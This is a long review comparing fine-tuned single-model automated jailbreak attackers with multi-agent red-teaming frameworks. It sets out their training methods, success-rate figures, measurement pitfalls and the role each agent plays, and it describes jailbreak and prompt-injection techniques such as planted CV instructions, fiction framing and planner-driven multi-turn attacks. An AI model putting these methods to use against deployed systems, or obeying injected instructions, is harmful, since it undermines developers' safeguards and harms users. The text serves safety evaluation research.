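# Language models as automated attackers: one fine-tuned attacker compared with several cooperating agents

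## What automated attackers are and how the two designs differ

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For large language models, it usually means looking for messages that lead a model to break the rules its developer set. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. Since 2022, researchers have also given much of the work to language models, which can write the messages, read the replies and try again. A model used this way is called an automated attacker, and the model it attacks is called the target.

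Automated attackers come in two main designs. In one, a developer trains a single model until it attacks well on its own. In the other, several models share the work without being trained for it, with one planning, another writing and another checking. The choice affects what a test costs, whether the attacker still works when a new target comes out, and how far anyone can trust the resulting success rate.

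### Why developers attack their own models

A developer cannot foresee everything users will type. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Testers who write every test by hand can miss attacks in the same way, because they can write only so many tests and only the ones they think of.

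Developers also want many attacks, because they train the next model to resist the attacks that worked on the last one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced an internal attacker of that name, says human exercises are slow to design and run and can't supply the volume and variety of examples that such training needs. OpenAI also runs an automated attacker against the agent in its web browser to find and patch weaknesses before outsiders exploit them, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

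A test that finds no weaknesses does not prove that a model is safe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that an evaluation covers only one moment and may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's user, who tries to get a reply containing content that the model should refuse to give, such as instructions for a crime.

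A prompt injection hijacks a model through text that it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve that CV for interview, and the model follows that instruction, harming the recruiter, who is its actual user. The attack works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and receives both as one stretch of text to continue. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one database programmers found for SQL injection.

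The CV is a case of indirect injection, in which a third party plants the instruction. In direct injection, the user types it to try to override the application developer's instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, treats both forms as breaches of an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or a tool's output.

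Injections are often easier to score than jailbreaks. Scoring a jailbreak means reading the reply and judging whether it fulfills the request. The goal of an injection is often an action, such as sending a private file to a stranger's server, and a program can check whether that action happened.

### One round, then a conversation

Most automated attacks use a loop of attacker, target and judge. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known version, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses ordinary models with no further training.

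The attacker receives a request that the target ought to refuse and writes a message meant to get it answered. A judge, which may be another language model, a small classifier or a fixed rule, reads the message and the target's reply and decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the attack stops. If not, the attacker receives the message, the reply and the verdict, assesses how the attempt went, and writes a new message. The procedure is "black-box", meaning that it needs only the target's replies and no access to its weights.

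In PAIR, the attacker keeps a record of its earlier attempts but the target does not, so each message starts a new conversation for the target. For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel, each with at most three rounds, for up to 90 replies from the target. Successes came most often in the first or second round, and further rounds added less and less. Much of PAIR's success therefore came from trying many different openings rather than from the refinement it is named for.

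A persistent human continues the conversation after a refusal instead of starting over. In a multi-turn attack, the target sees the whole conversation, and each message can build on the earlier ones. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort such attackers by how they use the target's replies. A static attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins and sends them regardless of the replies. *SEMA* (2026), the predecessor of SEMA-Auto, works this way because an attacker that ignores replies has far fewer possibilities to explore while it learns. An interactive attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. It usually relies on an in-loop evaluator, a judge whose verdicts during the attack determine whether it continues. SEMA-Auto needs no evaluator during the attack because it decides for itself when it has succeeded and then ends the conversation.

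Stopping after a success saves turns and can also protect the attacker's score. Feng and colleagues' main measure counts only the target's last reply, and they observe that an attacker that continues after a success may push the target back into refusing. A static attacker can therefore succeed at the second turn but be scored as a failure because the target is refusing again by the seventh.

### The two designs and the case between them

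A fine-tuned single attacker is one model whose weights a developer has trained to make it better at attacking. SEMA and SEMA-Auto are two examples.

A multi-agent framework divides the attack among several prompted roles. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern in security work, in which a planner breaks up the task, one or more executors carry out the steps, and a critic or verifier checks them. In an attack on a language model, the executor writes the messages. One model can fill all the roles under different instructions. According to the survey, this arrangement allows specialisation and parallel work, but it adds communication between agents and makes it difficult to trace the system's behaviour to any one part.

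The prompted single attacker stands between the two designs. It is one model that has not been trained to attack but is instructed to attack and revise its attempts, and PAIR is the standard example. Nearly every attack, including PAIR, also uses a judge, so the source of the attacking skill distinguishes the designs better than the number of models does. A fine-tuned attacker has that skill in its weights, while a framework gets it from the division of labour and the instructions for each role, on top of the underlying models' general ability. The prompted single attacker has neither attack training nor division of labour, which makes it the natural baseline for both. If a framework cannot beat one prompted model with the same number of tries, its extra roles add expense without improving the attack.

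The designs overlap in practice. OpenAI trained GPT-Red as a single attacker but also gave it a file system, a terminal and a tool for testing drafts on the target.

### How the field got here, and how training works

Perez and colleagues had one language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, then used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. They sent each question once, and the model that wrote it never saw the reply. PAIR, the following year, let the attacker read the target's replies and revise its prompts. By its judge's count, it succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. Each success on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost about three US cents. All those targets are now old, and the figures are useful mainly as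 a record of what an attacker could do by revising its prompts without training.

The trained attackers that followed rely on a few methods that developers also use to make ordinary chatbots. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of good output and adjusts its weights to make similar output more likely. For an attacker, the examples are attacks, and Perez and colleagues used questions that had already drawn offensive replies.

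Preference training starts from judgments about which of two outputs is better. Usually, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such reward models as proxies for the true objective, learned from rather noisy data. Some variants skip the reward model and train directly on the compared pairs.

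In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no example answers. The score can come from a reward model or from a direct check, such as whether a sum is right. As NIST points out, an attacker's score can come from a judge. The attacker then learns to produce whatever that judge accepts.

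Perez and colleagues soon encountered the main drawback of a fine-tuned attacker, diversity loss, in which it keeps repeating one theme that works. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". This defeats much of the purpose of testing, since a developer finds the same weakness thousands of times. A penalty for straying too far from the original model reduces the problem but also lowers the attacker's success rate. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied, and as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries.

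### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the judge records a success. ASR@K is the share of requests on which at least one of K allowed attempts succeeds.

If an attacker gets one attempt at each of ten requests and succeeds on four, its ASR@1 is 40%. If the same attacker gets three attempts at each request and succeeds on three more requests on the second or third attempt, its ASR@3 is 70%, even though only 11 of the 30 attempts (37%) may have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked, despite the word "attack" in its name.

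Large values of K can make almost anything look effective. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests from an earlier comparison that had reported a 31% success rate with one reply per request and no attack. When they generated 50 replies per request and turned up the model's randomness, the plain requests succeeded 83% of the time.

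What counts as an attempt also matters. Feng and colleagues count whole conversations, so ten attempts of three turns each take 30 replies from the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts each reply, so the same attacker would use up a budget of ten on the first turn of its fourth conversation.

### What an attack spends

Each reply the target generates is one target call. He and colleagues compare attacks by the number of target calls because every attack needs them and anyone can count them, even when the target is a commercial model and how much computation it uses is secret. Target calls are also the calls most likely to run out, since providers limit how fast a customer can send messages and may suspend an account that looks abusive.

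Attacker calls are generations by the attacking model or models, whether or not the text reaches the target. A framework whose checker rejects four drafts before approving a fifth has made at least ten attacker calls, five drafts and five checks, for one target call. Judge calls are additional, with one per round or turn if the attack uses an in-loop evaluator, plus those for the final scoring.

Only the fine-tuned attacker needs training. This happens before the first test and requires many model calls, because reinforcement learning has to send attempts to a target and have a judge score the replies. Training is easier to justify for a developer who will run the attacker on thousands of requests than for one who needs a single small test. Of the resources used, papers report human time least. Someone has to write the instructions for each role, choose the requests and check the judge. Chao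 and colleagues had three experts label 100 exchanges just to decide which judge to use.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers who introduce an attack and score it themselves also choose the targets, the requests, the judge and the number of tries, and they hope their method will win. Their figure may be sound, but it is comparable only with figures produced in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, on the same target and with the same judge. The paper counted the best of 392 replies per request for the new method, but only a single reply for the older one.

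A shared test removes the worst of these mismatches by running several attacks on the same targets under the same judge and, ideally, the same budget. In one such test of 11 attacks, He and colleagues gave every model-driven attack the same small open model as its attacker. This is fair in one sense, but it may disadvantage methods designed for a stronger model. He and colleagues were also presenting a new attack of their own.

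Developers' reports cover work that outsiders cannot study, including unreleased models and training at a company's scale. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which no university group could match. But it keeps the attacker internal, so nobody outside can repeat the tests without its help. GPT-Red also focuses mainly on prompt injection, whereas SEMA-Auto and Fair ASR measure jailbreaks. A success rate for one kind of attack can't be used to estimate the rate for the other.

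## Studies that train one model to attack like a person

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can also stop a model from writing attacks. When Zhao and Zhang (2025) tried Llama-3-8B as the attacker in PAIR for *Siren*, it refused to write the messages, so they could not report a success rate. GPT-4o, the attacker in another prompted method, produced nothing for one of the most serious requests in the test, probably for the same reason. Zhao and Zhang expect attackers that have not been fine-tuned for the task to become less practical as safety training improves.

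Fine-tuning can remove these refusals. It can also teach an attacker which messages work, a skill that a willing model does not necessarily have.

### Learning from conversations that worked

Siren is a single fine-tuned attacker model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It talks to its target for up to four turns and reads each reply before writing the next message. The models it attacked are now old, but the study is useful because it tested the stages of training separately.

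To make the training examples, Zhao and Zhang wrote a few conversations by hand, used a language model to produce variations, and filtered the results with human help. They ran these conversations on a strong model, such as GPT-4o, and kept the ones that drew a harmful reply. They also removed any goal that closely resembled a test request, which left 255 harmful goals in the final set.

Supervised fine-tuning on this set trained the attacker to write the next message, given the goal and the conversation so far. Preference training then used pairs of messages in which the worse one came from a weaker model that often wrote in the wrong language or ignored the required format. The attacker probably learned from many of these pairs to avoid obvious mistakes rather than to choose between two plausible attacks.

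With Llama-3-8B as the attacker, Siren succeeded on 90% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Mistral-7B, it succeeded on 70% against GPT-4o but only 24% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate test on 50 requests, training raised the Mistral attacker's success rate from 12% to 70% against GPT-4o and from 2% to 28% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The gain was smaller with Mistral-7B as the target, from 64% to 86%, because the untrained attacker already succeeded on most requests.

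With supervised fine-tuning alone, the attacker succeeded 68% of the time against GPT-4o, almost as often as after full training. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku it succeeded only 10% of the time, and most of the gain came with the preference training that followed. The sample is so small that each success changes the rate by two percentage points. With one version of the training conversations, the fully trained attacker did slightly worse than the untrained one against Mistral-7B. The attacker's size mattered little. Zhao and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the success rate against Llama-3-8B rose only from 26.5% to 30.0%.

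All these success rates come from a lenient judge. GPT-4 decided whether the target's reply contained anything potentially harmful without seeing the request, so a reply that had drifted to some other objectionable subject could still count. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, cite an earlier comparison of attacks in which Siren succeeded 33% of the time against the same version of Mistral-7B on which Zhao and Zhang reported 90%. The comparison counted the best of three attempts, which should have helped Siren, but its judge also saw the request. It used different requests too, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

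### Learning from the target's replies

An attacker trained on a fixed set of conversations mostly learns variations on attacks someone has already found, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try new messages on a live target. The studies below all use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores a group of attempts at the same request and reinforces those above the group's average.

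If every attempt in a group fails and gets the same score, the attacker learns nothing from that group. This is a particular risk early in training, when the attacker may refuse the task and the target resists most attacks.

*SEMA*, which plans all its messages in advance, first trains the attacker not to refuse by fine-tuning it on attack plans that it wrote itself without refusing. When the researchers skipped this step with a small Llama model, the model kept refusing and learned no attacks.

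In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) weakened a target model's safety training to three different degrees and let the attacker practise on the most weakened version first. When they used the unweakened model instead, successes were too rare for the scores to rise steadily. Before this stage, the attacker had imitated existing jailbreaks and practised writing varied attacks that kept to the goal. It sends only one message, so it cannot respond to a refusal.

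*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers directly against GPT-4.1 with a method called AdvGRPO. The judge gave partial marks for the target's reply and also graded the attacker's message, so two failed attempts could receive different scores. The attackers first learned to write single messages, then to hold a conversation.

The tests repeatedly use two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. HarmBench includes a classifier that reads the request and the reply together. The success rates in the table cannot be compared across rows because the targets, judges and numbers of attempts differ. The last column gives the nearest available comparison for each attacker.

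| Attacker | Base model | Trained against | Test and judge | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren, by Zhao and Zhang | Mistral-7B | No live target; examples from conversations that worked on a strong model | 50 AdvBench requests to GPT-4o; GPT-4 as judge | 70% | 12% for the untrained model |
| *SEMA* | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench, average of three targets; GPT-4o-mini as judge | 80.1% | 31.0% for supervised fine-tuning on successful attacks |
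| Jailbreak-R1, by Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Weakened versions of a target | HarmBench, average of eight targets; HarmBench classifier | 65.2% | 55.9% without the imitation stage |
| AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1; HarmBench classifier | 91.0% | 60.0% for the untrained model |

The AdvGRPO results give the cleanest measure of what training adds, because the untrained model received the same instructions and attacked the same target. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on HarmBench from 37.0% to 84.5%, a gain of 47.5 points, compared with 31 points for the larger attacker. A reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, started at 0.5% and reached 71.0% with single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that such models often identify the task as an attack and censor their own output.

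Removing refusals is not enough to make a good attacker, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models without their safety training. One such version of the 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.0%, below the ordinary version's 60.0%. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe scored only 11.5%. Most of the larger attacker's gain must therefore have come from learning which attacks work.

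The same test included a SEMA attacker built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. It scored 84.5%, about 25 points above the untrained model, even though SEMA trains against Llama models. AdvGRPO had trained directly against GPT-4.1, the model it was tested on. This counter-training may explain some of AdvGRPO's lead.

SEMA's own headline figure of 80.1% has a different weakness, because it covers all of AdvBench, including the four-fifths of requests the attacker saw in training. The overlap seems to have made little difference, since the success rate on the remaining fifth was similar and SEMA averaged 75.0% on HarmBench.

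Guo and colleagues reported that Jailbreak-R1 had a 62% success rate against GPT-4o on HarmBench. SEMA reports a rate of only 15.7% for the released attacker against the same model, using the same classifier and a subset of the same requests. SEMA's test allowed one attempt per request, whereas Guo and colleagues allowed up to five. Extra attempts make a large difference to this attacker, which succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 19.6% of requests with one attempt and 70.5% with ten.

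In one experiment, *SEMA* rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, dropping the usual check that the reply still addresses the original request. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which the target never refused but which never produced a success. Average success on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4% while refusals became rarer, so counting refusals alone would have made the worse attacker look better.

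### Which turn earned the success

Working out which messages in a conversation deserve the reward is called the credit-assignment problem, and it gets harder as conversations get longer. Suppose a five-turn conversation ends with a harmful reply. The first message may have made that reply more likely, and the third may have contributed nothing. If training gives every message equal credit, it reinforces the useless one too.

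Jailbreak-R1 sends only one message, so it doesn't have to divide credit among several. SEMA treats its whole plan as a single output and scores it by the target's last reply, so every message in the plan gets the same score. AdvGRPO scores each message by the reply it gets, so a message that draws a harmless reply scores low, even if it makes a later success possible. A second score, for how well the messages develop as a series, may partly make up for this.

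Park and colleagues give each message credit only for the reply it receives and the replies that come after it. If the judge scores the replies in a three-turn conversation 0, 0.8 and 0.1, the three messages receive 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Giving every message the total of 0.9 would credit the third for a success that happened before the attacker wrote it. Training then compares each message's figure with the figures for the same turn in other attempts at the same request.

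The first message still gets 0.9 even if the second would have worked without it. A single conversation can't show whether the first message mattered, but comparing several attempts can help, because conversations with weaker openings should do worse on average if the opening matters.

The resulting attacker, MJ, has only 4 billion parameters and was trained against Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues tested it on four targets with three sets of requests, using the HarmBench classifier to judge success. Each attacker had three attempts, and a success at any of five turns counted. On average, MJ succeeded on 98.3% of requests, compared with 86.6% for SEMA. A second version of MJ, which weighted immediate and later replies differently, reached 97.9%, so the exact weighting seems to matter little.

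Most of MJ's lead over SEMA on its training target, Llama-3.1-8B, disappears under a stricter count that includes only the last reply of a single conversation. By that count, MJ averaged a 71.4% success rate and SEMA 71.1%. MJ kept a clear lead on other targets, with 57.2% to SEMA's 43.9%, although neither attacker had much success against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

Each way of counting successes favors the attacker trained for it. SEMA is trained to obtain a harmful last reply, while MJ receives credit at every turn. In successful conversations, MJ first succeeds at turn 1.67 on average, compared with turn 3.06 for SEMA. An earlier success leaves more turns in which the target can go back to refusing. MJ also reads the target's replies and SEMA does not, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of credit assignment.

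### What "human-like" means

According to its full title, Siren simulates "real-world human jailbreak behaviors". Zhao and Zhang report two measurements relevant to this claim, fluency and closeness to the goal. They also built Siren to adapt to the target at every turn.

The Siren study measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means more predictable and usually more natural writing. Siren's messages scored 39, compared with 3,683 for GCG, an older method that searches for strings of characters that get past a model's safeguards and whose output often looks like gibberish. PAIR, a prompted attacker with no attack training, scored 24, better than Siren. Fluency can separate ordinary language from gibberish, but it is a poor guide to whether a person or a model wrote the text.

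Zhao and Zhang measured closeness to the goal by comparing the meaning of the attacker's messages with that of the original request. Siren averaged 0.589, while ActorAttack, a prompted method that used GPT-4o as its attacker, scored between 0.208 and 0.365. A high score suggests that the attacker kept pursuing its goal. It does not make the attack more humanlike, since a careful person might stay well away from the goal until the last message and would therefore score lower.

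Adapting to each reply is the most plausibly human of the three qualities, and Siren, AdvGRPO and MJ all do it. Zhao and Zhang compared attackers with different amounts of training, but they did not compare the trained attacker with a version that could not see the replies, so their results do not show how much adaptation contributes.

SEMA shows that an attacker can score highly without reading the target's replies. Its 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 92.5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1, compared with 90.0% for AdvGRPO's attacker, which does read them. AdvGRPO did better on HarmBench, whose requests neither attacker had trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that adapting to the target helps with unfamiliar goals. This remains a reasonable guess, because their attacker also differed from SEMA's in its training target and scoring.

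None of these attackers was trained on a record of human behaviour. Siren learned from conversations that researchers wrote and a model expanded. SEMA used no outside examples of attacks. Jailbreak-R1 came closer, because its imitation stage drew on a collection based on jailbreaks found in the wild, but a language model then rewrote them. A person can also continue for as long as they like, which none of these attackers can do. Zhao and Zhang say that longer conversations would require new training data and might cause Siren to drift from its task.

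Zhao and Zhang name a study of human red-teamers as the closest earlier work, but they compare Siren's results only with those of other automated attacks. Perez and colleagues' comparison with paid human adversaries covered single questions, not conversations. To test more directly whether Siren attacks like a person, researchers could give people and trained attackers the same requests and targets, then check whether both succeed on the same requests and by similar means. Without such a test, "human-like" mainly means that the attack is written in ordinary language and spread over several turns.

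### When an attacker keeps repeating itself

Training gives an attacker model no reason to move on from a trick, whereas a person can get bored with it or wonder what else might work. Perez and colleagues found that their trained attacker's attacks became less varied, and newer methods have not eliminated this problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the problem in AdvGRPO by training three attackers identically, except that two had different remedies meant to preserve variety. The first rewarded less predictable wording when the attacker became too predictable. The second adjusted each training step to keep the wording's overall predictability constant. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request.

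| Measure | No remedy | Reward for less predictable wording | Balanced training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The first remedy made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, and strengthening it made the text incoherent. The second remedy hardly changed the results. The researchers learned more from reading the attacks than from the scores. With no remedy or with the second one, the attacker almost always placed the request in the same kind of fiction. With the first remedy, the story's setting changed more often, but the approach remained much the same.

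Both remedies affect which individual words the attacker chooses, but the repetition is in its strategy. Training rewards whichever strategy works most reliably, so once the attacker has found one, training does not push it to explore others.

This matters most when developers use the attacks to strengthen a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained a target alongside an attacker, so that each had to adapt to the other. This training cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks against the target from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the rate for a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame, an earlier method of training both sides together, reduced the rate for those jailbreaks to 10.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range left the target unprepared for other kinds of attack. If so, even an attacker that succeeds on 90% of requests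 may not produce many of the attacks that people try.

During training, Jailbreak-R1 scores each attack partly on how much it differs in wording and meaning from the others in its group. Guo and colleagues report diversity scores of about 0.96 to 0.99 for the full method, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 without the imitation stage. Imitating existing attacks therefore seems to help, perhaps because the attacker starts with more strategies to choose from. But the diversity score measures the same qualities that training rewarded, and AdvGRPO's first remedy shows that such scores can improve while the strategy hardly changes.

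Repeated attempts offer a rougher but more independent check on variety, because an attacker that always sends nearly the same message should gain less from trying again. *SEMA* compares Jailbreak-R1 with ADV-LLM, another trained attacker, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM began ahead, with 27.9% against 19.6%, but after fifty attempts Jailbreak-R1 had reached 93.5% and ADV-LLM only 58.4%. This is good evidence that Jailbreak-R1's variety is useful, at least on that target.

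A success rate that levels off with more attempts is harder to interpret. SEMA succeeded on 37.6% of AdvBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B with one attempt and 68.7% with five. If every attempt at every request had an independent 37.6% chance of success, five attempts would have reached about 91%. The shortfall could mean that SEMA repeats itself or that some requests are much harder than others.

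Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding an attacker for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, which would address the cause more directly than varying its words. They also suggest training it with several sets of instructions and against a wider range of targets. A judge would still have to decide when two attacks use different strategies, and a poor judge would again reward superficial changes.

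Another remedy for repetitive attacks is to train several specialists instead of one general attacker. Red-Bandit, a design from 2025, trains each specialist in a different style of attack and chooses among them during a test according to how the target responds. The test as a whole can then be varied even if each specialist is repetitive. SEMA's results give this idea some support, since separate training runs from the same base model sometimes settled on different approaches. Using specialists requires more training, and the range of attacks depends on how well the developers chose the styles.

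## Studies that divide the attack among several agents

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) produces varied attacks by having one model write many plans before another starts the conversation. It uses four roles and requires no training. Later frameworks often use it as a baseline.

### How X-Teaming divides the work

The planner, GPT-4o, receives a harmful request and writes 50 conversation plans, each meant to end with the target answering the request. It writes them in five batches of ten and sees its earlier plans so it can avoid repeating them. Each plan sets out a scenario and a purpose for every turn.

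The framework picks ten of the plans at random and tries each in a separate conversation of up to seven turns. The attacker, Qwen2.5-32B, writes the messages based on the plan and the target's replies. After each reply, the verifier, also GPT-4o, scores it from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 5 ends the conversation as a success.

If the score rises or stays the same, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, an optimizer uses the verifier's comments to criticise and rewrite the last message, up to four times. These rewrites count towards the seven turns. If the attacker finishes the plan before using all seven turns, the planner adds more steps.

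Each request can therefore take up to 70 calls to the target model, and a single reply with a score of 5 counts as a success. With these limits, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues list PAIR at 39.0% and ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn method, at 84.5%. ActorAttack was slightly ahead on Llama-3-70B, with 85.5% to X-Teaming's 84.9%.

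X-Teaming is best known for succeeding on 96.2% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That result required higher limits: all 50 plans, ten turns per conversation and five optimizer tries, or up to 500 target calls per request. With the same limits, it succeeded on 67.9% of requests against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every plan had the same independent chance of success, 6.3% per plan would be enough to reach 96.2% over 50 plans. The result shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was vulnerable to a very persistent attacker, but not that a typical attempt was likely to work.

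GPT-4o's verdicts also decided the final score. They matched those of HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time on average. With hundreds of tries per request, the attacker has many chances to benefit from a mistaken verdict.

The planning seems to produce variety. X-Teaming scored 0.702 and ActorAttack 0.278 on a measure of how much plans for the same request differ in meaning. Such measures can miss a repeated strategy, however.

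### What each role adds

Rahman and colleagues tested parts of the framework on a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training for long conversations. With ten plans, seven turns and no optimizer, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests. One optimizer try raised this to 92.7% and two raised it to 97.6%, but with three or four it fell to 90.2%.

Running 40 plans without the optimizer also gave 97.6%. The optimizer helped about as much as running 30 more plans, with a limit of 70 target calls instead of 280. However, it needs extra attacker calls to write the criticism and the new messages.

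All these percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably used only 41 requests, which makes the figures less precise than they look. Without the optimizer, raising the limit from seven turns to eight increased the success rate from 70.7% to 92.7%, the same increase as the first optimizer try produced. With a limit of ten turns, the rate was only 87.8%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it fell because long conversations dilute the context, but a conversation ends when it succeeds, so extra turns cannot undo an earlier success. Chance differences between runs probably explain some of these changes.

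The same tests always included a planner and a verifier, so they don't show what either contributes. *PLAGUE* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by adding components one at a time to GOAT, a prompted single attacker that picks from a fixed list of strategies. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the attacks in every version. Each run allowed six calls to the target, and the better of two attempts counted.

The added components were:

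- **Backtracking**, which removes a failed exchange from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's record.
- **Reflection**, which gives the attacker a scorer's comments on each reply.
- **A planner**, which writes a two-step plan before the conversation starts.
- **Retrieval**, which shows the planner strategies that worked on earlier requests.

For each target, the table gives a success rate, which counts the replies that a judge accepted as answering the request, and a graded score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the reply was. A refusal scores 0.

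| Version | o3: success rate | o3: graded score | Claude Opus 4.1: success rate | Claude Opus 4.1: graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5% | 0.587 | 14.2% | 0.222 |
| With backtracking | 47.0% | 0.612 | 24.8% | 0.396 |
| With reflection as well | 59.0% | 0.761 | 25.7% | 0.402 |
| With a planner as well | 58.2% | 0.773 | 31.0% | 0.431 |
| With retrieval as well | 66.2% | 0.814 | 31.8% | 0.465 |

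Adding the planner lowered the success rate on o3 from 59.0% to 58.2%, a difference of fewer than two requests out of 200, while the graded score rose slightly. The planner probably made little difference on o3, although it added about five points on Claude Opus 4.1.

The other components also had different effects on the two targets. Reflection added 12 points on o3 and less than one on Opus, while backtracking added under three points on o3 and more than ten on Opus. *PLAGUE* names retrieval as the second most useful component on Opus. That is true by graded score, but by success rate the planner comes second and retrieval adds less than a point.

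The order in which components are added also affects how useful each one appears, because a component can fix only the failures that remain when it is added. The planner might have looked more useful on o3 if it had been added before reflection.

Changing the underlying attack method had a larger effect on Opus than adding some of the roles. Crescendo, another prompted single attacker, succeeded on 35.2% of requests by itself, more than the full framework built around GOAT. PLAGUE reached 46.7% when Crescendo replaced GOAT in the final phase. Replacing PLAGUE's planner with ActorBreaker's in that version reduced the rate to 39.1%, so the quality of the plans matters as well as having a planner.

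Planning helped more in a test against GPT-5. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mastermind, which has a planner, an executor that writes the messages, and a controller. The controller compares each reply with the reply expected under the plan, then continues, retries the turn or gives up.

The executor alone succeeded on 30% of 50 requests. Adding the planner raised the rate to 46%, and adding the controller raised it to 56%. The full framework, which also includes a store of past strategies, reached 66%. Each addition produced five to eight more successful requests.

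This test separates the roles less cleanly than PLAGUE's does. The controller can order retries, and the full framework can start a new attack with different strategies after a failure, so some of the later gains may come from more attempts.

### Memory instead of training

Mastermind builds its store of strategies by practising. Li and colleagues gave it 200 harmful requests that did not overlap with the test requests and let it attack Llama 3.3 70B. The planner reviewed the conversation after each failure and tried a new plan. When an attack succeeded, another model, the distiller, wrote a short description of the strategy that left out the details of the request. The distiller later merged descriptions that were very similar.

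For a new request, the framework looks up strategies that worked on similar requests and builds a plan from them. If the attack fails, the framework combines, removes or adds strategies and tries again, keeping the combinations that a judge scored highest. It does not change any model's weights.

Mastermind's process still resembles training, because the framework runs practice attacks before the first test, a judge selects which results to learn from, and the attacker performs better afterwards. Siren used successful conversations to adjust a model's weights, while Mastermind turns them into notes that it can later add to a model's prompt.

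Because the notes are text, a tester can read them, correct them or give them to a different model. Li and colleagues gave them to planners and executors that had not taken part in the practice, and success rates stayed above 75% against standard targets. But the new model must be capable enough to use the notes, and the framework must find the relevant ones. A mistaken judge can also fill the notes with strategies that never worked, much as it can reward the wrong behaviour in training.

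It is unclear how much Mastermind's store of strategies contributes. In the test of each component, the store raised the success rate by ten points, from 56% to 66%. In a separate test that varied the size of the store, the rate rose from about 36% with no strategies to 66% with all of them. The version with no strategies apparently lacked the repeated replanning that had helped the framework reach 56% in the first test. If so, the ten-point gain is the better estimate of what the store adds to a framework that can already learn from its failures during an attack.

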